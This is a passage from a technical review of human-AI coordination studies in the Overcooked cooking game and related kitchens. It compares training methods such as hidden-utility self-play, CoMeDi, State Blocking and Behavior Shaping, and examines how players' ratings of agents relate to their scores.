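Strouse and colleagues also searched the logs for clues to why some partnerships worked better. They first calculated how often each player moved. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved in 35 per cent of timesteps, or about 105 of the 300 in an episode. It moved more often than any other agent on every layout except Forced Coordination. The researchers took this as a sign of better coordination.

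The participant who found that some partners got "stuck" also wrote that others seemed to know they had to move around the player. When a partner got "stuck", it and the player blocked each other until the player gave way.

But time spent moving is an imperfect sign of good coordination. An agent that walks in pointless circles moves a lot. In Counter Circuit, the better plan is to pass ingredients across the counter, which involves less walking. A cook who waits beside a pot for the last few timesteps of cooking may also be doing the right thing.

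Like a collision count, the measure depends on both the agent's behaviour and the person's, since an agent that doesn't yield moves freely once the player has learned to stand aside. Researchers would need to record who stepped back in each narrow-passage encounter to tell an agent that yields from one that people have learned to avoid.

The second measure applies to layouts with two pots. It is the difference between the shares of a player's pot use that went to each pot, regardless of which pot the player used more. A player who uses only one pot scores 1, and a player who uses both equally scores 0. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 0.11, which means it used one pot 55.5 per cent of the time and the other 44.5 per cent. People scored 0.14, a split of 57 to 43.

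All the other agents strongly favoured one pot, as the self-play agents of 2019 had, which plausibly explains some of the difference in score. A person who uses both pots will eventually start a soup in the one the agent neglects, and will probably have to finish it alone. The habit does not explain why people preferred the human-model agent to the population-play agent, because both agents had it.

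A low score on this measure is not good in itself. Two players who each always use a different pot both score 1, but they have divided the work cleanly and may never get in each other's way. Two players who both score near 0 can still reach the same pot at the same time. The finding is useful because it shows that the agent did not force a fixed choice of pot on a partner who had none.

### Four minutes with each partner

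With 20 episodes and five kinds of partner, a player met each kind about four times, and the degrees of freedom in the paper's tests fit an average of exactly four. But for each layout, Strouse and colleagues drew four of the five kinds without replacement, so a player never met the same kind twice in the same layout. For example, a player who met the self-play agent in Coordination Ring had only one minute with it there.

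This limits what a player could learn about a particular agent. Suppose a player discovers, 40 seconds into an episode in Coordination Ring, that the partner only walks anticlockwise. This is useful for the remaining 20 seconds, but it helps little in Cramped Room and not at all in Asymmetric Advantages, where there is no loop to walk round. The player would also have to recognise the agent when it came back after other partners. One player remembered a partner by its colour, "the one in pink", but this helps only if the colour always belongs to the same agent.

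More general lessons could carry over. After several episodes, a player may have learned to step back at the first collision, or to watch what a new partner does before choosing a job. Some comments describe such adjustments. One player noticed that a partner would sometimes take a role, such as filling the pots, and stick to it. The player then took the other role, plating and serving, and found this the most efficient way to work. In the terms used earlier, the player adopted the agent's plan within a minute.

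Others had more trouble. One found some partners too chaotic to adapt to, and another wrote that finding a working strategy took quite some time with some partners but was almost instant with others. Erratic play, unlike a stubborn habit, gives a player nothing to plan around.

The study therefore mainly records first impressions and whatever workarounds people could find in a minute. It is good evidence about how people get on with a new partner, which is what Strouse and colleagues set out to study, but poor evidence about what happens once a person knows an agent's habits. Averages over whole episodes do not show whether play improved between the first 20 seconds and the last 20, and comparing a player's first and fourth meetings with an agent would not separate learning about the agent from the effects of general practice and a change of kitchen.

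The short meetings probably also affected the rankings. An agent with a rigid but predictable habit hinders a player most at the start, before the player has learned the habit, and someone who judges the agent after one minute has seen little beyond that stage. New partners have to adapt less to Fictitious Co-Play, so short meetings favor it. Its lead might shrink if players had time to learn the other agents' routes.

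## Hidden-utility self-play, free play and playing for score (2023)

The practice partners in Fictitious Co-Play differ in skill and in the routes they take, but all learned to earn points. People sometimes want something else as well, such as to cook a particular soup. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Chao Yu, Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues trained an agent with some partners that pursue a private reward, a method they call hidden-utility self-play (HSP). They also added a stage of free play to the human evaluation, after which participants ranked the agents and then played for score. Participants did not always score highest with the agent they had ranked first.

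### A partner with a private reward

The paper's main example is a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where a soup made from three onions or three tomatoes earns 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is still quicker overall. When Yu and colleagues ran Fictitious Co-Play there, every partner in the pool settled on onion soup, so the final agent learned only to fetch onions. If a person was making tomato soup, the agent added onions to the pot, and a mixed soup earns nothing.

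Adding more self-play partners would probably not have helped, because each new one would have the same reason to choose onions. The researchers instead changed some partners' goals. One player maximises the ordinary points, and the other maximises its own reward, R_w, which the first player cannot see. The researchers train the players towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own.

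The private reward is a weighted sum of game events:

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = φ(s, a₁, a₂)ᵀw = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φₘwₘ

Here φ lists which events occur when the players take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, and w gives the value of each event. The events include picking up an onion, putting it in a pot and collecting a finished soup. The sum can also include the points the team earns.

Suppose a partner gets 10 points for each onion it puts in a pot and loses 10 whenever it collects a finished soup, and also gets the team's points in full. If it fills a pot and its teammate collects and serves the soup, it earns 3 × 10 for the onions plus the team's 20 for the soup, or 50. If it collects the soup itself, it earns only 40. Such a partner will probably learn to fill pots and avoid serving, as a person might if they enjoyed one job and disliked the other.

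Three of the researchers had already worked on a similar idea in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021). In that paper, Tang, Yu and colleagues randomly varied the rewards in games where ordinary training kept settling on the same poor strategy. They then used the different strategies this produced as training opponents for an adaptive agent.

### Choosing 36 partners

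Yu and colleagues drew the weights at random from short lists of values, such as −10, 0 and 10 for putting an onion in a pot, rather than asking people what they liked. For the kitchens that serve only onion soup, the lists allow 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 combinations. They trained 36 partners with private rewards, each alongside a teammate that played for ordinary points.

Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so the next step was to remove near-duplicates. The researchers measured the variety in a set S of partners as

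ED(S) = Σ_{i,j∈S} Σ_k c_k |EC_k(i) − EC_k(j)|,

where EC_k(i) is the average number of times event k occurs in an episode with partner i. The factor c_k divides each count by the largest one for that event, so that frequent events do not drown out rare ones. The program started with one partner chosen at random and kept adding whichever partner raised the total most, until it had 18.

The other 18 partners had learned to play for points. They came from six agents, each saved at the start, middle and end of training, as in Fictitious Co-Play. To make the six agents differ from one another, the researchers used MEP, a method Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. MEP averages the action probabilities of all the agents in the group and gives each agent a bonus for actions that the group rarely takes. For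 an action with average probability p, the bonus is −α log p, where α sets its importance. If every agent moves up when in a certain corner, p = 1 and the bonus for moving up is zero. If only one agent in five moves right, p = 0.2 and the bonus for moving right is about 1.6α.

The final HSP agent trained for 100 million timesteps with partners drawn at random from these 36. Unlike the partners, it has a memory component.

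Tests with a human proxy supported both the filtering and the mixture. When the researchers skipped the filtering and kept all 36 partners with private rewards, the average score in Coordination Ring fell from about 160 to 139, even though the pool was larger. When they left out the MEP partners, the score in Counter Circuit fell from about 107 to 97. One reason may be that the weighted events don't include the direction a cook walks, so no choice of weights directly rewards walking clockwise, though a partner that firmly prefers clockwise circuits can still turn up by chance.

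Yu and colleagues trained three other agents to compare with HSP, using partner pools of the same size. One used Fictitious Co-Play, another used MEP, and the third, TrajDiv, used a method that Lupu, Cui and colleagues developed mainly for the card game Hanabi in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021). TrajDiv trains partners to differ over the whole course of a game, whereas MEP compares them one action at a time. All three pools can contain a wide variety of play, but none of their partners has a private goal such as cooking tomatoes.

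### Players who learn fall outside the theory

The paper also contains a mathematical argument for private rewards. It defines a strategy as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the kitchen. The researchers prove that, for any such strategy, some private reward makes it part of an equilibrium. They fix the strategy, let the teammate respond as well as it can, and then construct a reward that makes the strategy's more frequent actions more valuable. They also show that, with the right mixture of private rewards, training can come as close as desired to the best possible agent for a given population of people.

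Both results concern people who are consistent and do not adapt. Suppose a player in Coordination Ring starts out walking anticlockwise, runs into the agent three times and then switches to clockwise. The player now acts differently in a state they have been in before, so no single fixed strategy describes the whole episode. Learning a workaround changes a player's behaviour in this way, so the theory leaves out the players who matter most here. Yu and colleagues suggest extending the model to people who reason about how their partner reasons, but leave this for later work.

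The theory also allows any private reward, while the training method uses only weighted sums of events that someone has to think of in advance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used similar rewards in *ZSC-Eval* to generate partners for testing agents, and they acknowledge that hand-designed events may not fully represent the partners an agent will meet.

These gaps may do little harm in practice, because a person who adapts is usually easier to play with than one who never does, and the HSP agent can also adjust within an episode. But an agent that has only practised with fixed partners has no experience of a partner who changes plans to suit it. For example, if both cooks change direction after a collision, they can collide again on the other side of the ring. *CooT* later used partners with private rewards to train an agent that adapts from one episode to the next, although those partners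 did not learn either.

### Free play, then 24 games for score

For the human study, Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. More than 90 per cent had never played Overcooked. The kitchens were Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit, Distant Tomato and Many Orders. Many Orders was new. It has three pots and accepts onion soup, tomato soup and a soup of one onion and two tomatoes.

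Each volunteer played with all four agents in one kitchen. In the first stage they could explore how the agents behaved for as long as they liked. They then commented on the experience, such as whether the agents were cooperative and comfortable to play with, and ranked the agents by how helpful they were. In the second stage the researchers told them to score as highly as they could over 24 games, three with each agent in each of the two starting positions.

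The researchers slowed the agents to roughly human speed by adding seven idle steps before each of their actions. In earlier trials, people had felt uncomfortable with much faster agents, which left them little to contribute. Slowing the agents also makes the study more informative about workarounds, because the score depends more on what the person does. When an agent can make most of the soup alone, the team may score well however the person copes.

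People have more reason to put up with an agent's habit when they play for score than in free play. A player who wants to make tomato soup in free play loses little by trying, and soon finds out whether the agent helps. When told to score highly, the same player has good reason to give up on tomatoes and cook onions with the agent. The score then reflects how well the pair can do once the person has gone along with the agent's plan, while the ranking can still reflect how the agent responded to the person's own plan. Yu and colleagues recognise that people may adapt to the agent when they play for score, so they also examined how the pairs behaved in those games. They treat human feedback as their main measure for a different reason. A person with their own preference may play in a way that earns fewer points, and the score may then hide how much the agents differ.

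Free play also lets people test the agents instead of cooking. Carroll and colleagues had left such games out of their main analysis.

The separation is imperfect, though. The researchers asked players to rank the agents by how much they helped, and some players probably judged this by the soups they delivered. Free play always came first, so the rankings reflect early impressions, while the scores come from more experienced players. A second ranking after the scored games would have shown whether people grew more tolerant of an agent once they knew its habits, but the researchers did not ask for one.

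Each person played six scored games with each agent in the same kitchen, far more than in the study by Strouse and colleagues. The paper averages the repeats, so readers can't tell whether people did better in their third game with an agent than in their first.

### Twelve rankings per kitchen

To compare two agents, A and B, Yu and colleagues took the share of players who ranked A higher and subtracted the share who ranked B higher:

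preference for A over B = N_A/N − N_B/N

If 8 of the 12 players in a kitchen rank A higher, 3 rank B higher and one ranks them equally, the preference for A is 8/12 − 3/12 = 5/12, or about 0.42. If one of the eight ranked B higher instead, it would drop to 7/12 − 4/12 = 0.25. Even the original split is weak evidence that people in general prefer A, because a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur about 23 per cent of the time if they liked the two agents equally.

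The formula also leaves out how strongly people feel, so a player who found A slightly more helpful counts as much as one who found B unbearable.

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP | HSP in the free-play rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 339.3 / 321.3 | 329.7 / 324.2 | 329.0 / 318.8 | 336.0 / 318.8 | First |
| Coordination Ring | 185.0 / 180.7 | 193.3 / 183.6 | 184.7 / 176.8 | 185.5 / 188.9 | Behind MEP |
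| Counter Circuit | 127.7 / 118.3 | 136.9 / 134.5 | 112.6 / 105.0 | 158.0 / 155.2 | First |
| Distant Tomato | 351.3 / 320.5 | 341.9 / 313.9 | 327.1 / 316.0 | 331.6 / 305.9 | First |
| Many Orders | 312.4 / 321.3 | 322.0 / 319.2 | 312.9 / 334.2 | 384.3 / 380.7 | First |

*Average points per scored game with human partners, with the agent in the first / second starting position, from the study by Yu and colleagues.*

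HSP clearly led on both score and ranking in Counter Circuit and Many Orders. In the other three kitchens, the rankings matched the scores less closely.

In Asymmetric Advantages, people strongly preferred HSP even though all four agents scored about the same. Yu and colleagues think every team had reached the highest possible score there and in Coordination Ring, which would leave people to judge the agents on other grounds. They do not say what players in Asymmetric Advantages liked about HSP. One of the scores there may also be wrong, because TrajDiv and HSP have identical entries in the second position (318.8, with a spread of 48.97). The averages could match by chance, but the matching spreads suggest a copying mistake.

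### Waiting by the pot in Coordination Ring

Players in Coordination Ring complained most about blocking. The Fictitious Co-Play and TrajDiv agents tended to fetch a dish as soon as one pot was full and then wait beside the pot. A cook waiting there blocks the narrow loop, though in a roomier kitchen the habit would be sensible because the cook can take the soup out as soon as it is ready.

These agents did not step back when a person tried to get through, so the person had to turn back. They also failed to take the other route to the dishes when the person blocked their path, so the person had to move out of the way. In their summary of the players' comments, Yu and colleagues write that only the HSP agent could make way for the other player, and that the others could not free themselves once stuck. They do not report how many players mentioned each problem.

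Yet the players in this kitchen ranked MEP above HSP, and the difference in scores is too small to explain why. Averaged over the two positions, MEP teams earned 188.5 points and HSP teams 187.2, a difference of about one soup in every 15 games.

MEP may have avoided some of the stand-offs. Zhao and colleagues had watched their own MEP agent play with people in the same kitchen, and saw it deliver soups clockwise or anticlockwise depending on where the person stood. If an agent chooses the free direction, nobody has to give way, and a player could easily prefer this to an agent that meets them head on and then backs off. Avoiding stand-offs would also fit the comments, whose detailed examples of blocking involve only Fictitious Co-Play and TrajDiv. But Zhao and colleagues relied on selected recordings, and the 2023 study used a retrained version of MEP with a memory component.

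With only 12 players, the order of MEP and HSP could also be due to chance. But MEP's good result is more believable because Wang and colleagues also ranked it first in Coordination Ring in a later study with 145 people, with Fictitious Co-Play second and HSP third.

### Passing onions in Counter Circuit

To pass onions in Counter Circuit, the cook at the bottom puts them on the middle counter and the cook at the top moves them into the pots. Yu and colleagues report that only HSP could play both roles. It passed onions more often than the other agents, and its teams delivered about one more soup per game than the MEP teams, which came second.

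If a person passes onions but the agent does not pick them up, the onions pile up on the counter, and the person has to stop passing and carry them round the loop. This works, but every soup takes longer and both cooks are back in the same narrow corridor. The lower scores of the other teams are consistent with this, though the paper does not track whether individual players changed their plan after a failed pass.

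Yu and colleagues note on the paper's project page that when HSP started at the bottom, it tended to walk to the top after passing three onions. Three onions make one soup, so the agent may have been moving on to the next subtask. A person at the top who expected a steady supply of onions would instead have had the agent enter their part of the kitchen. The person could move to the bottom and take over the passing, which is an easy workaround once they have noticed the pattern.

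Wang and colleagues also ranked HSP first in Counter Circuit with human players. But Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) later found in *Who is Helping Whom?* that leading agents, including HSP, often failed to respond when a partner tried to cooperate by passing items.

### The middle pot in Many Orders

Many Orders has one pot near each player and a third in the middle. Most participants said that the Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and TrajDiv agents used only the pot in front of them. The agents ignored the middle pot even when the person was trying to use it.

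The logs match the comments. The HSP agent collected an average of 5.64 soups from the middle pot per scored game, compared with 2.03 for MEP, 1.93 for Fictitious Co-Play and 1.33 for TrajDiv. HSP teams averaged about 383 points, and no other team reached 325.

These counts cover only soups that the agent collected, so even where the number is low, the person may have filled and emptied the middle pot alone. Many players probably tried this, as it is the obvious workaround for a neglected pot. But a person who looks after two pots while the agent looks after one does not have time for all the work, and some of the soup will wait. The difference of about 60 points remained even though people were trying their best to score, so whatever they did about the middle pot did not make up for the agent's neglect.

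The difference is also large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Each average in the table presumably comes from 36 games, three for each of 12 players. If the games were independent, HSP's lead over the next-best agent would be more than five times its standard error in the first position and more than three times in the second. Games by the same person are not independent, so the true uncertainty may differ somewhat, but the result is much firmer than the differences in Coordination Ring.

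It is less clear whether private rewards taught the HSP agent to use the middle pot. This is plausible because its pool included partners that favored or avoided particular jobs, and an agent making up for such a partner will sometimes need to work at every pot. But the researchers did not test different versions of the pool in Many Orders to see which partners mattered.

### Onions in the tomato soup

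In Distant Tomato, adding an onion to a pot that already holds tomatoes ruins the soup and wastes the long walk to fetch them. The Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and TrajDiv agents each made this mistake 0.37 to 0.41 times per game and never helped to fill a pot with tomatoes. The HSP agent made the mistake 0.21 times per game, and correctly added an average of 1.41 tomatoes per scored game to pots where a tomato soup had been started.

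Before the human study, Yu and colleagues tested the agents with a simple program that only put tomatoes in pots. Fictitious Co-Play averaged 15.6 points with this partner, and HSP averaged 277.9. HSP lost this advantage when people played for score. Fictitious Co-Play teams averaged 351.3 and 320.5 points in the two positions, and HSP teams averaged 331.6 and 305.9. Averaged over both positions, HSP had the lowest score of the four agents.

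The reversal most likely happened because people, unlike the program, could switch to onions. Cooking onions is an almost perfect workaround for an agent that keeps using them, because it stops soups from being spoiled and is also the fastest way to score. The player gives up only a preference for cooking tomatoes, and that preference earns no points.

According to the project page, almost all of the players agreed that HSP was the best partner in this kitchen. This is the study's clearest case of people favouring one agent and scoring at least as well with another, so judged by score alone, the onion habit would have looked harmless.

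The difference in score is weak evidence by itself, because scores varied from game to game by about 60 to 80 points around each average. If these figures are standard deviations over 36 games, Fictitious Co-Play's lead is only about as large as its standard error in either position, so it could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that HSP ranked better without any gain in score.

If HSP teams did score a few points lower, the reason may be that HSP let people do what they wanted. In games where the person preferred onions, HSP teams averaged 340.3 points, only slightly less than the 343.7 of Fictitious Co-Play teams. Most of HSP's shortfall must therefore come from the remaining games. Perhaps more people kept cooking tomatoes with HSP because the agent helped them, and accepted that the soup was slower. Checking this would require knowing how many people cooked tomatoes with each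 agent, which the paper does not report.

The result also depends on whether the researchers foresaw the preference. When they drew private rewards for Distant Tomato, the value of picking up a tomato could only be 0, 10 or 20, so the pool was likely to include partners that strongly favoured tomatoes. During training, all four agents also received extra points for helping to finish a tomato soup already started, but those without tomato-favouring partners had little chance to earn them. A player whose preference was not on the list of events, such as always walking the same way round the kitchen, might not get the same help.

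## Ratings of obstruction and preference set beside scores (2023 to 2026)

Players in Yu and colleagues' study complained about blocking in their own words. Such comments show that an agent annoyed someone, but not how many people it annoyed or whether they preferred another agent. Other researchers have put the same complaints into questionnaires, so every player rates every agent on them.

### Eight statements after two short games

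*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* introduces an agent called CoMeDi, which learns from eight artificial players with different conventions. The researchers train the eight one after another, rewarding each new player for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with whichever earlier player suits it best. If two players can swap partners without losing points, their differences matter little, so a low score together is a sign that their conventions clash.

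This reward has a loophole, because a player can learn to recognise strangers and sabotage the game. For example, it might put a plate in an odd place and stop cooking if its partner doesn't pick the plate up. The researchers therefore add mixed-play, in which an episode starts with a random mixture of both players' actions and switches to ordinary self-play without warning. A player that has begun to sabotage the game then loses points with its own copy. Training minimises

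−J(π, π) + αJ(π, π\*) − βJ_M(π, π\*),

where J is a pair's average score, π is the new player, π\* is the most compatible earlier one and J_M is the score after the switch. The weights α and β set how much the second and third terms count. CoMeDi itself learns to imitate all eight players while also practising with its own copy.

The user study compared CoMeDi with a self-play agent and two others. XP was made in the same way as CoMeDi but without mixed-play. ADAP learned from players whose training rewarded them for choosing different actions, whether or not the differences affected the score. Twenty-five people played two 40-second games with each agent in Cramped Room, then did the same in Coordination Ring. After each pair of games they rated eight statements from 1 to 7. Three of these concern habits directly:

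- "The AI was consistent in its actions."
- "The AI agent frequently blocked my progress."
- "The AI followed my lead when making decisions."

In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi teams averaged 3.68 soups, compared with 2.48 for XP, 2.24 for ADAP and 2.08 for self-play. CoMeDi also did best on every survey measure, including blocking. In Cramped Room it again had the highest score (4.72), followed by XP (4.28), self-play (3.68) and ADAP (3.36).

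The consistency statement is hard to interpret because an agent can be consistently bad, as one player said of the self-play agent. An agent that always blocks the same corridor deserves a high rating for consistency. That consistency helps a player find a workaround, but it doesn't make the agent pleasant to play with. Two short games also give players little basis for a rating. One player moved clockwise with XP throughout the first game and called it perfect, then found the same agent too lazy to fetch an onion or a plate in the second.

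The comments describe habits that a rating can't convey. In Cramped Room, ADAP stood at a full pot holding an onion that no longer fitted, while a player with a plate waited to collect the soup. XP once picked up a plate just after the player had taken one, and held it until the player had put the next three onions in the pot. Taking over this neglected subtask got the agent moving again, presumably because there was now a soup for it to collect.

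The researchers describe a similar problem as a limitation of their method. Some agents in Cramped Room picked up an onion and relied on the person to fetch a plate. If the person didn't, the agent stood still, because none of the players it had learned from ever refused to do so.

### Obstruction in ratings and in logs

Zhang and colleagues used similar statements in their November 2026 study of an agent called CECP. They trained a set of self-play partners in many computer-generated kitchens, froze them, and then trained CECP with them, again in many kitchens. CECP also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. It never trained in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, the two layouts used in the human study.

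Each of the 73 participants played in only one of these layouts, once with each of the six agents, in random order. After every episode, they rated from 1 to 5 whether the agent "adapted to me when making decisions", whether it acted consistently, whether it "frequently got in my way" and whether its behaviour was frustrating.

People scored higher with CECP than with any of the other five agents, and rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the answers about consistency.

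Asking about frustration and obstruction separately is useful because an agent that stands idle in a corner can frustrate a player without ever being in the way. Adapting to a player also differs from following the player's lead, since an agent can step aside in a corridor but still choose its own jobs. The 2023 and 2026 ratings therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

In a Cramped Room example that the researchers analysed, CECP tended to move away from partners taken from an early stage of training. If it does the same with human beginners, they would have more room to move, which may partly explain its good rating on obstruction. But the example comes from games with artificial partners, in a layout that the human study did not use.

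Kang and colleagues measured obstruction from movement logs in their State Blocking study of May 2026. Their agent, SBC, practises partly with its own copy and partly with partners that avoid certain states of the game. Such a partner receives the reward

r̃ = r − α Σ 1/(‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε),

where r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the state it has just reached, and s̃ is a state to avoid. The penalty grows as the partner gets closer to s̃, α sets its strength, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner still has to make soup, so it learns a detour or a different division of work.

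Some states are hard to do without, such as the one in which a cook picks up a plate. The program estimates ΔV, the value the team loses when a partner avoids a state, and chooses that state for the partner to avoid with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so all states are equally likely to be chosen at first, and the choice later favours states that the team can spare. Without practice with these partners, the agent's average score with separately trained copies of itself in Counter Circuit fell from 168 points to 38.

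Forty people each played 35 episodes of 60 seconds, one with each of seven agents in each of the five layouts. After each episode they rated the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" from 1 to 7. SBC had the highest ratings, the highest scores and the fewest collisions per delivery.

These three results are less independent than they look, because a team that delivers more soups will have fewer collisions per delivery even if it collides just as often. SBC teams delivered 2.9 soups per episode on average, and teams with the ordinary self-play agent delivered 1.2. If both collided 12 times per episode, collisions per delivery would be about 4 for SBC and 10 for self-play. The ratio is undefined for an episode with no deliveries. Collisions per minute would separate obstruction from score better.

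The average over layouts also hides differences between kitchens. Players can't collide in Asymmetric Advantages or Forced Coordination, so any difference in collisions between agents must come from the other three kitchens. The published event counts are also slightly inconsistent. Teams with one of the agents, E3T, delivered an average of 2.6 soups, which need 7.8 ingredients, but put only 7.3 in pots. This discrepancy affects the collision measure's denominator.

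A player's rating can also differ from the log because of who is at fault. If a person stands in front of the pot that the agent needs, the log records collisions, but the person may not feel that the agent was in the way. None of these three studies reports both a blocking rating and a collision count for the same games. With both measures, researchers could see how many collisions it takes before players mind, and whether players still feel obstructed once they have learned to keep clear.

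### Five studies side by side

Two other studies report both scores and opinions. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used a related game about making burritos. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) used Overcooked to study whether people like to control their partner's behaviour. In the first of its two experiments, people compared a self-play agent with one called BS.

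| Study | People | Layouts | Episodes with each agent | Order by score | Order by rating or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit | 1 | CECP first of six | CECP best on adaptation, frustration and obstruction |
| Yang and colleagues | 66 | Burrito-PO | 1 | PIP, GOAT, GAMMA | PIP, GAMMA, GOAT |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | All five | 5 | SBC first of seven | SBC best on teamwork |
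| McDonald and Gonzalez, first experiment | 59 | All five | 10 | BS ahead of self-play in four layouts | BS preferred in the same four |
| *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* | 25 | Cramped Room and Coordination Ring | 4 | CoMeDi, XP, then ADAP or self-play | CoMeDi best on every measure in Coordination Ring |

*Studies that report both scores and players' opinions. The order by choice for Yang and colleagues counts first choices.*

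In all five studies, the agent with the best overall score also received the best ratings or the most votes. The 2021 split between equal deliveries and unequal preference and the 2023 Distant Tomato ranking therefore look like exceptions. But the winner was always the researchers' own new agent, and researchers have little reason to publish a new agent that loses. The table therefore mostly shows that people like an agent that is clearly better, and shows much less about how they choose between two agents that score about the same.

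Scoring well can also raise an agent's ratings on every statement, because a player who has had a good game may call the agent adaptive, human-like and never in the way without thinking much about each one. This general good impression could partly explain CoMeDi's top ratings on every statement in Coordination Ring.

### Forty-eight first choices and a small reversal

Yang and colleagues found both a large and a small gap in scores in their October 2026 study. They used Burrito-PO, which takes the burrito kitchen from Li and colleagues' 2025 study and limits each player's view to the seven-by-seven area of tiles around their own cook. Players chop and grill fillings, boil rice, assemble burritos and wash plates. A partner can be out of sight for much of the game, so its habits are probably harder to learn than in Overcooked.

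The three agents train differently. GAMMA, introduced in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trains with partners produced by a generative model, a program that learned from recorded games to imitate many styles of play. Each style corresponds to a list of numbers, z, and the program picks a new z at random for every training episode.

GOAT uses the same generator, but a second program chooses z to make practice harder. It selects styles with high regret, which is the difference between what the generated partner scores with a copy of itself and what it scores with the agent in training. A partner that can't cook scores badly with everyone and produces little regret, so the chosen partners are mostly competent cooks that the agent has not yet learned to work with.

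PIP builds on GAMMA by training its generator on what both players could see and by having the agent estimate where an unseen partner is and what it will probably do next. Yang and colleagues retrained GAMMA and GOAT for the restricted view, so the results are not a test of the original versions.

After a tutorial and a minute of free practice, each of the 66 participants played one two-minute episode with each of the three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which, and then ranked them. PIP teams averaged 476.0 points, and 48 participants ranked PIP first. GOAT teams averaged more points than GAMMA teams (370.4 against 355.7), but fewer participants ranked GOAT first (8 against 10).

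PIP's lead in both first choices and average score is unlikely to be due to chance. If people had chosen at random, each agent would have received about 22 first choices. PIP received 48, almost seven standard deviations more. The average scores have standard errors of 18 to 23 points. Even if we treat the scores as coming from separate groups of people, PIP leads GOAT by about 3.6 standard errors and GAMMA by 4.

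The reversal between GOAT and GAMMA, by contrast, depends on a lead of 14.7 points for GOAT. That is less than one correctly made burrito is worth, and only about half a standard error by the same calculation. Everyone played with both agents, so a paired comparison would be more precise. But for the lead to be significant, the correlation between people's scores with the two agents would have to be above about 0.9, which is unlikely after a single two-minute game with each.

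The difference in first choices is even weaker evidence. Only 18 people put GOAT or GAMMA first, with 10 choosing GAMMA and 8 choosing GOAT. If they had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about 81 per cent of the time. One person switching from GAMMA to GOAT would have produced a tie. If people really did prefer GAMMA by 10 to 8, a study would need more than 600 people choosing between the two to have a good chance of detecting it.

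The questionnaire gives the reversal slightly more support. GAMMA's average rating was higher than GOAT's in all six categories, by 0.18 (adaptability) to 0.42 points (coordination) on a seven-point scale. These six results are not independent, because the same people were judging the same two games, and someone who had a bad game with GOAT probably marked it down in every category.

Yang and colleagues tested PIP against each of the other agents but did not test GOAT against GAMMA. The 48 people who chose PIP also put one of the other two second, so a comparison of the full rankings would use everyone's opinion instead of 18 people's. Until someone does this, it seems sensible to treat the two agents as about equally good and equally liked. Their scores with artificial partners don't show which is better either. GOAT scored more than GAMMA in a ring-shaped burrito kitchen (77.3 against 48.5),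 but less in a version of Counter Circuit with a restricted view (325.9 against 349.6).

### Letting players choose the habit

McDonald and Gonzalez, who later ran the 20-episode CoGrid study, let players change the agent instead of working around it. They trained an agent by a method called Behavior Shaping (BS). Besides the team's reward for each soup, the agent earns

ω₁ × its own deliveries + ω₂ × onions it puts in a pot + ω₃ × soups it puts in a dish.

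The training program draws the three reward weights at random for every episode and shows them to the agent. A positive weight encourages a subtask and a negative one discourages it. This resembles the private rewards of hidden-utility self-play, except that the adjustable reward belongs to the agent itself. After training, the agent is frozen, but a person can still set the weights to get a different partner without further learning.

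The first experiment tested whether the BS agent was a good partner when nobody adjusted it. Its three weights were set to zero, and 59 people played 45-second rounds with it and with a self-play agent, choosing between the two after each pair of rounds. Teams with the BS agent scored higher, and people preferred it, in all four layouts other than Forced Coordination. McDonald and Gonzalez attribute the exception to one cook doing all three adjustable subtasks in that layout, so that changing the weights adds no variety to what the other cook does.

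For the second experiment, 116 people each played in two of the five layouts. They received a bonus for every soup. In each layout they played three rounds under each of three conditions:

- **Controllable:** the player chose whether to encourage, discourage or leave neutral the agent's deliveries and its filling of pots.
- **Fixed:** the player could see the settings but not change them.
- **Hidden:** the player could neither see nor change the settings.

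In the fixed and hidden conditions, the program chose the settings at random for each player but never discouraged both subtasks. After every round, players rated how enjoyable, predictable and effective the partner was on a 21-step scale. For the tenth round, they chose one of the three kinds of partner.

The researchers used a regression to compare the conditions at equal scores, adjusting also for the layout, the settings and differences between players. People rated a partner whose settings they could change higher than one whose settings were hidden, by 2.09 steps for predictability, 1.55 for effectiveness and 1.39 for enjoyment. Showing the settings without allowing changes raised the predictability rating by 1.76 steps, but the increases in effectiveness (0.39) and enjoyment (0.18) were not significant. People were most likely to choose the controllable partner for the last round.

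In the same regression, each additional soup went with an increase of 1.23 steps in enjoyment, so control was worth roughly the same as a little more than one soup. This suggests how a partner could be more popular than one that scores slightly better. A lead of two or three soups would still outweigh control, so control is no substitute for a competent partner.

In Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, people tended to choose settings that encouraged one subtask and discouraged the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people want a predictable partner. It could equally mean that players wanted a job of their own. An agent that fills the pots and leaves the serving to the player is predictable and also gives the player something to do, so the choices don't distinguish between the two motives.

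People rated partners higher when they thought the partners had followed the settings. The effect on ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment was larger when people had chosen the settings themselves. A stubborn habit may therefore be more annoying in an agent that is supposed to take instructions.

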